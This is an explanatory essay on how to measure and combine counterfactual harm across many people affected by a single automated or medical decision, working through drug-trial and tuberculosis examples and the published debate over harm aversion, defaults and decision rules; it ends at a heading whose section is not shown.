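# Aggregating counterfactual harm across many individuals affected by one AI decision

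## What it means to harm one person, and to harm many

On the most common definition, a decision harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Harm in this sense is *counterfactual* because establishing it requires comparing what happened to her with what would have happened otherwise, which is hard even for one person. A treatment protocol, a driving policy for a fleet of cars or an algorithm for allocating donor organs applies one decision to thousands of people, and will often leave most of them better off and some worse off. Judging such a decision as a whole requires combining the separate gains and losses. Statisticians, decision theorists and moral philosophers have proposed different ways of doing this, which can lead to different judgments of the same decision.

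### One rule, a thousand patients

Suppose, hypothetically, that an automated rule prescribes a drug to 1,000 people with the same serious disease, of whom 500 would survive the year without the drug and 700 would survive with it. The rule adds 200 survivors, but we can't tell from these totals whether the drug kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

Each patient has two *potential outcomes*, one for each action the rule could take. Write Y0 for what happens to her without the drug and Y1 for what happens with it, where 1 means survival and 0 means death. Her doctors will only ever see one of the two, since she either takes the drug or does not. Two outcomes with two possible values each make four *response types*:

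- **Saved**: she dies without the drug and survives with it (Y0 = 0, Y1 = 1).
- **Harmed**: she survives without the drug and dies with it (Y0 = 1, Y1 = 0).
- **Survives either way** (Y0 = 1, Y1 = 1).
- **Dies either way** (Y0 = 0, Y1 = 0).

Terminology varies between papers. *Uncovering Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Pragmatic Gerontology Trials* (2025) uses the terms "protected", "harmed", "always-survivors" and "never-survivors", while *Beyond Conditional Average Effects* (2026) sorts people into groups for whom the treatment is useful, harmful, harmless or useless. The *fraction harmed*, the share of people whom the treatment harms, is also called the "treatment harm rate" or "fraction negatively affected".

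The saved outnumber the harmed by exactly 200, whatever the mix of types. The 700 who survive with the drug are the saved plus those who survive either way, and the 500 who survive without it are the harmed plus those who survive either way. The people who survive either way are counted in both totals, so the difference of 200 is the number saved minus the number harmed. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the same identity in probabilities. The chance of benefit minus the chance of harm equals the difference between the two survival rates, which statisticians call the average treatment effect.

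So very different drugs can produce the same pair of totals:

| Response type | Drug harms nobody | Drug harms 150 | Drug harms 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | 200 | 350 | 500 |
| Harmed | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Survives either way | 500 | 350 | 200 |
| Dies either way | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| *Survivors without the drug* | *500* | *500* | *500* |
| *Survivors with the drug* | *700* | *700* | *700* |

### What a trial can and cannot show

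Even a good experiment would not reveal which column is the true one. Suppose researchers run a randomised trial on these patients, letting chance decide who gets the drug. The two halves of the trial will be alike, apart from luck, and the researchers will find only that about 70 per cent of the treated half and about 50 per cent of the untreated half survive.

To know whether the drug harmed a treated woman who died, the researchers would need to know what would have happened to her without it, and nobody observed that. The untreated half shows how often people like her die without the drug, but not whether she would have died. In the terms of *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026), randomisation identifies the survival rate under each treatment but not the joint distribution of the two outcomes, that is, which Y0 goes with which Y1 in the same person.

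Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that even unlimited trial data determine the fraction of people harmed only in degenerate cases, where, among people with the same recorded features, everyone in at least one arm of the trial has the same outcome. If every untreated patient died, for instance, the drug could not have harmed anyone, so the fraction would be zero. Otherwise, many values fit the data equally well. In his example from website testing, half of users click on the old version of a page, and half click on the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking. *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* points out the same problem in medicine, where a treatment with no average effect may still help and hurt a large part of the population if the benefits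 and harms cancel out.

The data do set limits, though. With 1 for survival:

max(0, P(Y0 = 1) − P(Y1 = 1)) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(P(Y0 = 1), P(Y1 = 0))

The lower limit is above zero only when survival falls under treatment. If 500 people survive without a drug and only 450 with it, the drug must have harmed at least 50. Here survival rises, so 0.5 − 0.7 is negative and the lower limit is zero. The upper limit follows from the fact that every harmed patient is among both the 500 who would survive without the drug and the 300 who die with it. The harmed cannot outnumber the smaller group, so the limit is min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3. The drug therefore harms between 0 and 300 of the 1,000 patients.

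These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that no analysis of the same two survival rates can narrow them, but they may still be a poor guide to the likely figure. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes that the true value reaches the ends of the range only under extreme conditions. In the example, 300 harmed would require that every patient who dies on the drug would have lived without it. The middle column of the table gives the figure if a patient's two outcomes are independent (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15). That figure is probably too high for many real drugs, since a patient strong enough to survive untreated is presumably more likely than average to survive treatment, but this is a guess about biology and the trial offers no evidence for it.

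There are two ways to get a narrower answer. One is to use what the researchers know about the patients. Suppose a blood marker splits the 1,000 into two groups of 500:

| Group | Survive without the drug | Survive with the drug | Possible number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low marker | 100 | 350 | 0 to 100 |
| High marker | 400 | 350 | 50 to 150 |
| Everyone | 500 | 700 | 50 to 250 |

Applying the bounds inside each group and adding the results shrinks the range from 0–300 to 50–250. Kallus proved that this procedure gives the tightest range the data allow, and the range narrows further the more the recorded features separate people. In this example, a better rule is to treat only the low-marker group. Under that rule 750 people survive, 350 who took the drug and 400 who did not, and the number harmed falls to between 0 and 100.

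The other way is to assume that the treatment harms nobody, as the gerontology paper in effect does. Every untreated survivor would then also have survived with treatment, and every treated patient who died would also have died without it. In the example, only the first column fits this assumption, with 200 people saved, 500 who survive regardless and 300 who die regardless. The assumption may well be reasonable for a particular treatment, but an analysis that relies on it can't test whether the treatment harms people, because it rules out harm from the start.

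Researchers disagree about whether a decision maker should care about a number that no experiment can measure. In *Rejoinder to “Perspectives on ‘harm’ in personalized medicine”*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) contrast counterfactual harm, which depends on response types, with an "interventionist" definition that needs only what experiments can show.

### Worse off than what?

So far, "harmed" has meant worse off than without the drug. This makes no treatment the *default*, or point of comparison, and a different default would put different people in the harmed group. Suppose doctors already have an older drug, on which 650 of the 1,000 patients would survive. On the new drug, only 50 more would survive. If the older drug is the default, a patient who dies on the new drug but would have survived on the older one counts as harmed, even if she would also have died untreated.

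Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build their measure around a default action. They start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. "Not performed it" is vague, so they let the user of the measure name the alternative: a placebo when the question is what a medicine does, or standard clinical practice when the question is whether a doctor was negligent. If U is a number for how well off the person is, then for any one way things could have gone

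harm = max(0, U under the default − U under the chosen action)

and the benefit is the same with the two terms swapped. Neither can be negative. A person who comes out ahead suffers zero harm, and her gain goes into a separate account. Averaged over everything that might happen, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected U between the chosen action and the default. The constant 200 in the drug example is a special case of this result.

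Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *level* of wellbeing in place of a default action. They allow that this level may depend on context and that people may disagree about it. In one of their cases, an automated system reads brain scans more accurately overall than human doctors, but it sometimes misses a tumour that a surgeon could have removed, and one such patient dies. Her family compares her outcome with what would probably have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the fair comparison is with the outcomes possible under that policy. The two sides can agree on every fact about the scan and still disagree about whether the hospital harmed her.

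The default can reverse a recommendation too. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues imagine a patient who can take a medicine that keeps him stable, worth 0.5 on a scale from death at 0 to full health at 1, or have surgery that will either cure him or kill him. Let the chance of death in surgery be 10 per cent. *Expected harm* is the size of each possible harm times its probability, summed over the possibilities. If the default is full health, the medicine has an expected harm of 0.5, because he certainly falls half a unit short, and the surgery has an expected harm of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. If he has lived on the medicine for years and regards that as normal, the default might instead be 0.5, though his prospects are the same. The medicine then does no harm and the surgery has an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the medicine is less harmful.

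### A policy as a list of risks

*On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy that affects many people as a list (p1, p2, ..., pn), where p1 is the probability that the policy harms the first person, p2 the probability that it harms the second, and so on. For simplicity, the paper assumes that everyone harmed suffers one unit of harm, so the policy's expected harm is the sum p1 + p2 + ... + pn.

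Suppose the drug harms 150 of the 1,000 patients and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Each patient then has a 0.15 chance of being harmed, so the list of probabilities is 0.15 repeated a thousand times, and its sum is 150. If a genetic test could identify each patient's response type, the list would change to 150 ones and 850 zeros, with the same sum.

Heidari and colleagues make a similar point with one unit of harm and 100 people. A policymaker could impose the harm on one person for certain, toss a coin between two people, draw among three, or hold a lottery in which all 100 have a 1 in 100 chance of being harmed. The expected harm is one unit under each policy. Most people would still not regard the four policies as equivalent, and the researchers try to explain this with probability weighting, the tendency to treat small risks as larger than they are.

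The list also omits how the risks are connected. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) discusses two thought experiments by the philosopher Michael Otsuka that have the same list. In "Wheel", a giant roulette wheel in the sky releases one ball over California, which will kill exactly one of forty million people. In "Guns", each of the forty million has a separate gun pointed at them, which has a one in forty million chance of firing, independently of the others. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, as is the expected number of deaths, which is one. But Wheel is certain to kill somebody, while in Guns there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, a 26 per cent chance that at least two people do, and an 8 per cent chance that at least three do.

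### Before and after the lottery

In Wheel, a comet is about to cause a disaster, and the government can avert it in one of two ways. It can set off the wheel over California, or it can take a course that will certainly cause one man in Florida, Bob Johnson, to lose a leg.

An *ex ante* judgement is based on each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Every Californian faces a one in forty million chance of death, about the same sort of risk as crossing a road or cooking with gas. Johnson faces the certain loss of a leg. His complaint is far stronger than that of any single Californian, so the government should spin the wheel. An *ex post* judgement is based on the harms that some people will in fact suffer, whoever they turn out to be. Someone in California is certain to die, and death is worse than the loss of a leg, so the government should spare the Californians. Otsuka's intuition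 is that Johnson should lose the leg. Steuwer holds that spinning the wheel is permissible because, before it spins, the government would not be imposing certain death on any particular person.

Guns is more awkward for the ex post view, since there may be no victim. Steuwer suggests that the view's defenders should reason about "the worst-off Californian", whoever that turns out to be, and discount this person's complaint by the 37 per cent chance that no gun fires.

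The contrast also matters outside science fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a man who has enjoyed the benefits of cars all his life and then dies in an accident that was nobody's fault. He might well have accepted a tiny risk of death beforehand in exchange for those benefits, but in hindsight he would have been better off in a city without cars. For contractualists, who hold that moral principles must be justifiable to each person, it matters a great deal which of these two moments the justification should address.

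If nobody can tell the 1,000 patients apart, each has a 50 per cent chance of dying without the drug and a 30 per cent chance with it, so ex ante every one of them has reason to want the rule. Ex post, the rule may have killed up to 300 people who would otherwise be alive. Once the blood marker is available, the high-marker patients no longer have even an ex ante reason to want the rule, because the drug lowers their chance of survival from 80 per cent to 70.

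### Five ways of combining the harms

A list of individual harms and benefits, whether judged ex ante or ex post, is still not a verdict. The main proposals for turning one into the other are these:

- **Add net effects.** Sum everyone's gains and losses against the default and choose the policy with the highest total, so that the drug scores +200 in every column of the first table.
- **Count the harmed.** Compare policies by how many people each one leaves worse off than the default, and prefer the lower number.
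- **Weight harms more than benefits.** Multiply each harm by 1 + λ before subtracting it from the benefits, where λ is the decision maker's *harm aversion*, so that with λ = 1 one death caused cancels two lives saved.
- **Cap total harm.** Set a limit on the fraction harmed in advance, and among the policies that stay within it choose the one with the best average outcome.
- **Compare claims person by person.** Find the strongest complaint that any one individual has against each policy, and choose the policy whose strongest complaint is the weakest, without adding up the complaints of different people.

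## Two drugs with the same death rate

If we judge policies by adding up net effects, two treatments that leave the same number of people dead get the same score. Richens and colleagues give an example to show why this might be a mistake. A disease kills half of the people who go untreated. Drug 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom then die of the disease. Drug 2 cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20 per cent. Both drugs leave 20 per cent of patients dead. Richens and colleagues say that doctors still systematically favour drug 1, because it never kills a patient who would have recovered without it.

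Suppose a health service has to choose one of the drugs for a million patients:

| Compared with no treatment | Drug 1 | Drug 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Harmed | 0 | 100,000 |
| Survives either way | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Dies either way | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| *Total deaths* | *200,000* | *200,000* |

Drug 2 kills 200,000 people, and the table lists half of them as harmed because half of all patients would have recovered untreated. This assumes that the drug is just as likely to kill a patient who would have recovered as one who would have died. A trial could not confirm that assumption. It would show the same survival rates for both drugs, and those rates are compatible with any number harmed from 0 to 200,000. We can tell the drugs apart only because we know that drug 1 does nothing when it fails, while drug 2 kills the patient.

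### The price of harm aversion

Richens and colleagues propose that a decision maker should choose the action with the highest value of

expected U − λ × expected harm

with U for the patient's wellbeing and λ for harm aversion, as before. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, drug 1 scores 0.8, drug 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, and leaving patients untreated scores 0.5. With λ = 0 the two drugs tie, and with any positive λ drug 1 wins. This is the same as weighting harms by 1 + λ, since expected U already counts every harm once.

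Here harm aversion only breaks a tie, so it leads to no extra deaths. But suppose drug 1 were slightly worse and cured 50 per cent of patients, so that 250,000 of the million died. With λ = 1, drug 1 would still score higher, at 0.75 to 0.7. The health service would be accepting 50,000 extra deaths to avoid causing 100,000. If drug 1 did not exist, a decision maker with λ above 3 would leave everyone untreated, and 500,000 people would die instead of 200,000.

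Reducing harm may sometimes mean giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues also applied their method to a model of drug doses based on trial data, and report that it found significantly less harmful doses without sacrificing efficacy. But the rule doesn't guarantee this.

The rule works the same way for a million patients as for one. Beckers and colleagues point out that it calculates the harm to society by summing the harms to individuals. A hundred thousand deaths scattered across a country therefore count the same as that many deaths in one ethnic group, which is one reason they prefer a model that penalises disproportionate harm to identifiable groups.

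### A different count of the harmed

Beckers and colleagues agree that drug 1 is less harmful than drug 2, but they count the harm differently. On their analysis, drug 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and drug 2 harms 20 per cent, which is 160,000 and 200,000 people in every million.

They reach a different conclusion from Richens and colleagues for three reasons. They compare each drug with every alternative, including the other drug, while Richens and colleagues compare it only with no treatment. They also take being cured as the default, because such effective treatments exist. Finally, they use a broader idea of causation than the "but-for" test, which counts a drug as a cause of death only if the patient would have lived without it.

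Assume that the effects of the two drugs and of no treatment are independent of one another. On drug 1, 200,000 patients die. Drug 2 would have cured 80 per cent of them, so 160,000 people died because they received drug 1 instead of drug 2. The remaining 40,000 would have died whatever the doctors did. Drug 1 had no effect on them, so it did not cause their deaths.

On drug 2, 200,000 patients also die. Of these, 160,000 would have lived under at least one of the alternatives, and the other 40,000 would have died whatever the doctors did. But drug 2 killed those 40,000 before the disease could, so on Beckers and colleagues' account it caused their deaths too. These 40,000 deaths account for the entire gap between 16 and 20 per cent. Someone who thinks it makes no difference to such a patient whether the drug or the disease kills him should conclude that the two drugs are equally harmful.

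Beckers and colleagues' most serious objection to the original count is that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, even though half of her patients die. On their own approach, leaving the million patients untreated would harm 460,000 people, because 92 per cent of the 500,000 who die would have survived on at least one of the drugs. This seems right to me as a criticism of minimising harm alone, but Richens and colleagues' rule also counts survival, and it recommends drug 2 over no treatment unless λ is above 3.

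### Men and women with identical trial results

Choosing between drug 1 and drug 2 requires knowing how each one works. Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that data can sometimes reveal the harm directly. In their hypothetical trial of a new drug, among both men and women, 49 per cent survive with the drug and 21 per cent survive without it, a net gain of 28 percentage points.

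The manufacturer then surveys people who could choose whether to take the drug. In both sexes, 70 per cent took it. Among men, 70 per cent survived whether they took it or not. Among women, 27 per cent of those who took it survived, compared with 70 per cent of those who didn't.

Researchers are usually wary of surveys like this because people who choose a drug may differ from people who avoid it. Mueller and Pearl make use of that difference. Take 100 men, of whom 70 would choose the drug and 30 would avoid it:

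- In the survey, 49 of the 70 choosers survived with the drug. The trial shows that 49 of the 100 would survive if everyone took it. The choosers account for all 49, so none of the avoiders would survive with the drug.
- In the survey, 21 of the 30 avoiders survived without the drug. The trial shows that 21 of the 100 would survive if nobody took it. The avoiders account for all 21, so none of the choosers would survive without the drug.

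The drug therefore saves 49 men and kills 21. The same subtraction for women shows that it saves 28 and kills none.

| Per 100 people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | 49 | 28 |
| Harmed | 21 | 0 |
| Survives either way | 0 | 21 |
| Dies either way | 30 | 51 |
| *Survivors if all take the drug* | *49* | *49* |
| *Survivors if nobody does* | *21* | *21* |

This requires the trial and the survey to cover the same population, and each person to respond to the drug the same way whether they chose it or a researcher assigned it. Most combinations of trial and survey results would give only a range, but Mueller and Pearl picked numbers that give exact answers.

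They conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has a real decision to make. They don't give a rule for making it. Beckers and colleagues read them as suggesting that doctors should treat only if

probability of benefit > (1 + λ) × probability of harm

which is the same trade-off as in Richens and colleagues' rule, with no treatment as the default. Women pass this test for every λ. Men pass it only if 0.49 > (1 + λ) × 0.21, so a policymaker whose λ is above 4/3 would withhold the drug from them. Of every 100 men, 79 would then die instead of 51. The policy would spare the 21 men whom the drug would have killed, and lose the 49 whom it would have saved, at a net cost of 28 lives.

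To show why harm matters to an individual patient, Mueller and Pearl imagine a drug that relieves pain and leaves the death rate unchanged at 10 per cent. It might have no effect on anyone's survival, or it might save 10 per cent of people and kill a different 10 per cent. They think everybody would regard the drug as safe in the first case, but that in the second, people who could manage without the pain relief would be too frightened to take it.

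I'm not sure the fear would be reasonable. A patient who can't tell how she will respond has a 10 per cent chance of dying in both scenarios, whether or not she takes the drug. If she turns down the pain relief, she must care about something besides her chance of survival, perhaps whether her own choice causes her death. People plausibly care about this, but it is less clear that a health service should let 28 more men in every 100 die because of it.

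### The population-level reply

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided". They defend the standard rule of statistical decision theory, which is to choose the treatment under which more people with the patient's known features survive. No other rule that uses the same information can save more people. In the example, if doctors treat all men, 49 per cent survive. If doctors instead give the drug only when the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm (λ = 2 in the formula above), they withhold it and 21 per cent survive. Dawid and Senn find it difficult to see how this could be ethical.

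They also doubt that response types exist. Saying that a patient "would have survived" without the drug assumes that his outcome under each treatment was already fixed, which they think makes sense only in a fully deterministic universe. Even then, doctors would lack the information to predict his outcome and would have to rely on probabilities.

They object on practical grounds to combining trials with surveys, because the people in the two are rarely alike. They cite TARGET, a study of osteoarthritis drugs with two nearly identical sub-studies. Some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen, and others compared it with ibuprofen. The patients in the two sub-studies differed in important ways from the start, and outcomes differed between the sub-studies even among patients taking lumiracoxib. A trial and a market survey will probably differ more than these two halves of one study did.

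Even if we accept the data, asking each man whether he wants the drug and treating only those who do would be better than treating all men or none. Every man whom the drug would save wants it, and every man whom it would kill does not. This policy would raise survival among men to 70 per cent. Dawid and Senn show more generally that whenever a trial and a survey together determine the fraction harmed exactly, we can use a patient's preference to predict his outcome with certainty under at least one of the treatments.

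Mueller and Pearl would presumably welcome this policy. They suggest looking for a marker that identifies the men at risk, and they calculate the same 70 per cent survival rate if doctors find one. The disagreement is about what to do for a man when nobody knows his preference and there is no marker.

### Harm within known features

Harm can still be defined in the population-level view. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) defines *interventionist harm* as giving a patient a treatment that has a worse expected outcome than the alternative among people with the same relevant features. A feature is relevant if doctors have measured it and know whether treatment helps or hurts people who have it, on average. If a doctor knows only that her patient is a man, prescribing the drug does not harm him in this sense, even if he is one of the 21 it kills. Prescribing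 it does harm him in this sense if she also knows that he would have avoided the drug.

Sarvet and Stensrud argue that this is closer to how medicine treats the principle "first, do no harm". When trials find two treatments equally good, a doctor who prescribes either one has met the standard of due care, although some of her patients would have done better on the other. They make a similar argument about American malpractice law, where liability depends on whether the bad outcome would have occurred "but for" the doctor's actions. On one interpretation, a doctor is liable only if it was possible to determine this with certainty at the time. In that case, the patient's outcome under each treatment was predictable from known features, so there is no need to appeal to unobservable response types.

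Under this definition, harm oddly depends on what the doctor knows. The same prescription to the same man can become harmful once somebody asks him what he wants. Defenders could reply that a doctor can only be expected to act on the information she has, but that sounds more like a reason not to blame her than a reason to say the man was unharmed.

Sarvet and Stensrud's most important argument is that "in general, more people will die" if policymakers use counterfactual utilities. They start from a result by the statistician Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, who showed that a harm-averse policy is equivalent to minimising deaths subject to caps on the probabilities of harming a patient and of failing to save one. The standard policy minimises deaths without caps. Adding a cap can never reduce the number of deaths and will often increase it.

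The arithmetic is correct, but it won't persuade someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, because that person already accepts that avoiding harm may lead to more deaths. Sarvet and Stensrud anticipate this objection and reply that patients will almost never learn their own response type, so nobody could check by direct observation whether the policy had achieved its aim. They think it is harder to justify a government imposing a policy based on beliefs about unobservable types than a patient holding such beliefs.

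Another problem is that the data usually give only a range for how many people the drug harms. Dawid and Senn describe another survey. Combined with the same trial results, it shows that the drug harms between 0 and 12 people in 100 and saves 28 more than it harms. With λ = 3, the harm-averse rule recommends the drug if it harms 9 in 100 and withholds it if it harms 10. Data from more patients would not show which is true. The decision maker could plan for the worst case, minimise the largest possible regret or assign probabilities to the values in the range. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that these methods can lead to different decisions even with unlimited data, and that the standard rule doesn't require anyone to choose between them.

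### Do the two approaches detect the same harms?

Mueller and Pearl replied in a commentary. As quoted in Sarvet and Stensrud's rejoinder, they claimed that a "counterfactual approach is vital for effective decision-making policies" and offered the men's data as a case where only counterfactual analysis would detect that a treatment is harmful.

Sarvet and Stensrud answer that the comparison was unfair, because Mueller and Pearl used the survey in the counterfactual analysis but not in the interventionist one. If we use it in both, we can separate the men by which treatment they would choose. Taking the drug raises the death rate from 30 to 100 per cent among men who would avoid it, and lowers the rate from 100 to 30 per cent among men who would choose it. We can therefore find the harm with an interventionist analysis too, and identify which men are at risk.

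They prove that this holds generally. If the trial and the survey can properly be combined, the data imply that the drug harms somebody in the counterfactual sense if and only if the data also imply that it is worse on average for the choosers or for the avoiders.

This seems a good answer to the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect harm, but the two approaches can still lead to different decisions. If a man arrives unconscious and nobody knows what he would have chosen, a doctor following the standard rule treats him, while a doctor with λ above 4/3 does not.

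Beckers and colleagues criticize both sides. They note that the standard rule is the harm-averse rule with λ = 0, and they think their objections to taking no treatment as the default also apply to Mueller and Pearl. They also observe that the whole debate concerns harm to a single patient, while health policy typically concerns groups.

### What trial data can settle

Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, ask which views about harm a decision maker could act on using ordinary data. They describe each view by its *loss*, a number for how bad a decision is. A standard loss depends only on the decision and its outcome, while a counterfactual loss can also depend on what would have happened under the other options. A policy's *risk* is its average loss.

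A counterfactual loss is *additive* if each potential outcome contributes to it separately. With two options, it has the form

loss of decision d = a(Y0, Y1) + b(d, Y0) + c(d, Y1)

where the first term can combine the two outcomes in any way but must be the same for both decisions. Koch and Imai prove that data can identify the difference in risk between every pair of policies, whatever the population is like, if and only if the loss is additive. They assume that treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded features, and that everyone has some chance of receiving each option.

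The first term may depend on how many people would survive under both options, which we cannot learn from a trial, but this term cancels when we compare two policies. The rest of an additive loss does not depend on that number.

Harm aversion does depend on the overlap. A person is harmed if Y0 × (1 − Y1) equals 1, and this expands to Y0 − Y0 × Y1, where Y0 × Y1 is the overlap. Setting λ = 2 in Mueller and Pearl's example adds two extra units of loss for each person the drug kills who would otherwise have lived. For 100 men, treatment then has a loss of 51 + 2 × 21 = 93, compared with 79 for no treatment. For 100 women, the losses are 51 and 79. A doctor following the rule would give the drug to women but not to men, even though the trial results are identical, so the doctor could not work out what the rule recommends from the trial alone.

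One might hope to keep some concern for counterfactuals by choosing a loss that is additive. Suppose each death counts as 1, and we add a regret of r whenever the patient would have survived under the other option:

- loss if treated = (1 − Y1) + r × Y0
- loss if untreated = (1 − Y0) + r × Y1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 + r) × (Y0 − Y1). Regret makes the difference between the options larger, but never changes which one is better for any r of zero or more. For men, the average difference is −0.28 × (1 + r), so treatment is always better. Koch and Imai prove that with only two options, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some standard loss.

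So with two options, a decision maker's view of harm is either one that trial data cannot fully support or one that she could have expressed without counterfactuals. This supports Dawid and Senn's side of the debate but doesn't settle it. The theorem is about what we can learn from data, and people can reasonably care about things we can't learn that way. It also doesn't cover Mueller and Pearl's survey, where people's choices are related to how they would respond to treatment.

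With three or more options, an additive loss can make the choice between two of them depend on what would have happened under a third, which is impossible with a standard loss. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release a defendant, release him under supervision or detain him until trial. The judge might regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released without supervision, and this regret is additive because it depends on one potential outcome at a time. Her choice between supervision and detention can then depend on how many defendants would have committed no crime if released without supervision. If she also wants an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, the loss is no longer additive, because that penalty depends on two potential outcomes at once.

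The health service choosing between drug 1 and drug 2 also has three options if we include no treatment, but the harm done by drug 2 again depends on two outcomes for the same patient, surviving untreated and dying on the drug. A trial of all three options would show survival rates of 50 per cent untreated and 80 per cent on either drug, and any additive loss that uses the same terms for both drugs would rank them equally. To justify preferring drug 1, the health service would need other evidence about how the drugs work. Post-mortems might show that drug 2 had poisoned the patients who died on it, but not how many of them would have recovered untreated.

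## Three tuberculosis treatments and a game of Russian roulette

Drugs 1 and 2 leave each patient either alive or dead. Most treatments have a wider range of results, and doctors often choose among more than two treatments. A health service that counts the people each treatment harms can then prefer the first treatment to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with an invented case about tuberculosis (TB).

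### Six outcomes and three treatments

Most people diagnosed with TB have a latent infection, which may later become active and kill them. Antibiotics can clear it, but if the drugs are too weak, or the patient does not take them properly, the bacteria can become resistant. Sawant and Stensrud rank six outcomes from worst to best:

1. Death from TB within a year
2. Extensively drug-resistant TB, which resists even strong antibiotics
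3. Multidrug-resistant TB, which resists weak antibiotics
4. Latent TB
5. Cure with some side effects
6. Cure without side effects

For 600 patients, the three treatments would have these results:

| Treatment | Worse result | Better result | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 die (1) | 500 still have latent TB (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 300 develop extensively resistant TB (2) | 300 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
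| Weak antibiotics | 500 develop multidrug-resistant TB (3) | 100 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

If an outcome's rank measures how good it is, the three treatments are equally good on average. By the population-level criterion, none of them is harmful compared with the others.

Counting individuals gives a different result. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit the 300 patients they cure. The other 300 develop extensively resistant TB, which is worse than latent TB but better than death, so they benefit only if they would have died untreated. A trial can't show how many of the 100 patients who would have died untreated are in this group, so the number could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Strong antibiotics therefore benefit between 300 and 400 patients (1/2 to 2/3) and harm the rest.

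Compared with strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics also benefit 1/2 to 2/3 of patients. The 300 patients who would develop extensively resistant TB on the strong drugs all do better on the weak ones, where the worst result is multidrug-resistant TB. The 300 whom the strong drugs would cure do worse on the weak drugs, unless they are among the 100 who recover on them without side effects. Between 0 and 100 of these patients could be in that group, so 300 to 400 patients benefit in total.

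The last comparison is between no treatment and weak antibiotics. Without treatment, 500 patients still have latent TB, which is better than multidrug-resistant TB but worse than a cure. At most 100 of them would have recovered on the weak drugs, so between 400 and 500 patients (2/3 to 5/6) are better off with no treatment.

Suppose the health service switches to a new treatment whenever it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. It would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment. If each switch cost a little money, the service could repeat this cycle forever, paying each time and returning to where it started. Its preferences are *intransitive*, which violates one of the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk.

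### A majority at every step

Knowing how each patient would respond to each treatment would not remove the problem. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population that fits all the trial results, and in which healthier patients tend to do better on every treatment:

| Patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | weak, strong, none |
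| 200 | 4 | 5 | 3 | strong, none, weak |
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 3 | none, weak, strong |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 3 | weak, strong, none |

In each of the three comparisons, 400 patients do better on the preferred treatment and 200 do worse. Every patient has a consistent order of preference, and each of the three orders in the last column applies to 200 people. This is the same pattern as Condorcet's voting paradox, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

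Sawant and Stensrud blame the circle on the fact that counting ignores the size of harms and benefits. Strong antibiotics save 100 people from death, while up to 100 people benefit from weak antibiotics only by avoiding side effects, yet each of these people counts once. The population-level criterion takes size into account and always gives a consistent ranking, but the ranking depends on the value of each outcome:

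| Values of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | **6.0** | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | **6.7** | 5.0 | 5.8 |

All three sets of values respect the order of the six outcomes. Someone could put the treatments in any order by choosing suitable values, so the population-level criterion makes the ranking consistent but doesn't determine what it should be.

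Sawant and Stensrud also consider weighting each harm more heavily than each benefit, by a factor of 1 + λ. Because nobody has the same outcome on two of these treatments, the service should then switch only if the share of patients who benefit is at least (1 + λ)/(2 + λ). With λ between 0 and 1, the trials can't show whether the service should switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics or from strong to weak. With λ above 1, it should refuse both switches. This breaks the circle, but in the population of 600 described above, the service would stay with whichever treatment it started with. Sawant and Stensrud also question whether the same λ should apply to both switches, because they consider the harm from the second a bigger loss. A patient harmed by the first switch gets extensively resistant TB instead of latent TB, while one harmed by the second loses a cure.

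The measure of harm that Richens and colleagues propose accounts for the size of each harm. Their rule allows a switch only if it increases average wellbeing by more than λ times the expected harm. Every allowed switch raises average wellbeing, so no series of switches can return to the start, even if the default changes with each one. The tuberculosis example is therefore a good argument against measuring harm by counting the people harmed, but a much weaker one against giving harms extra weight.

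### What a fixed default costs

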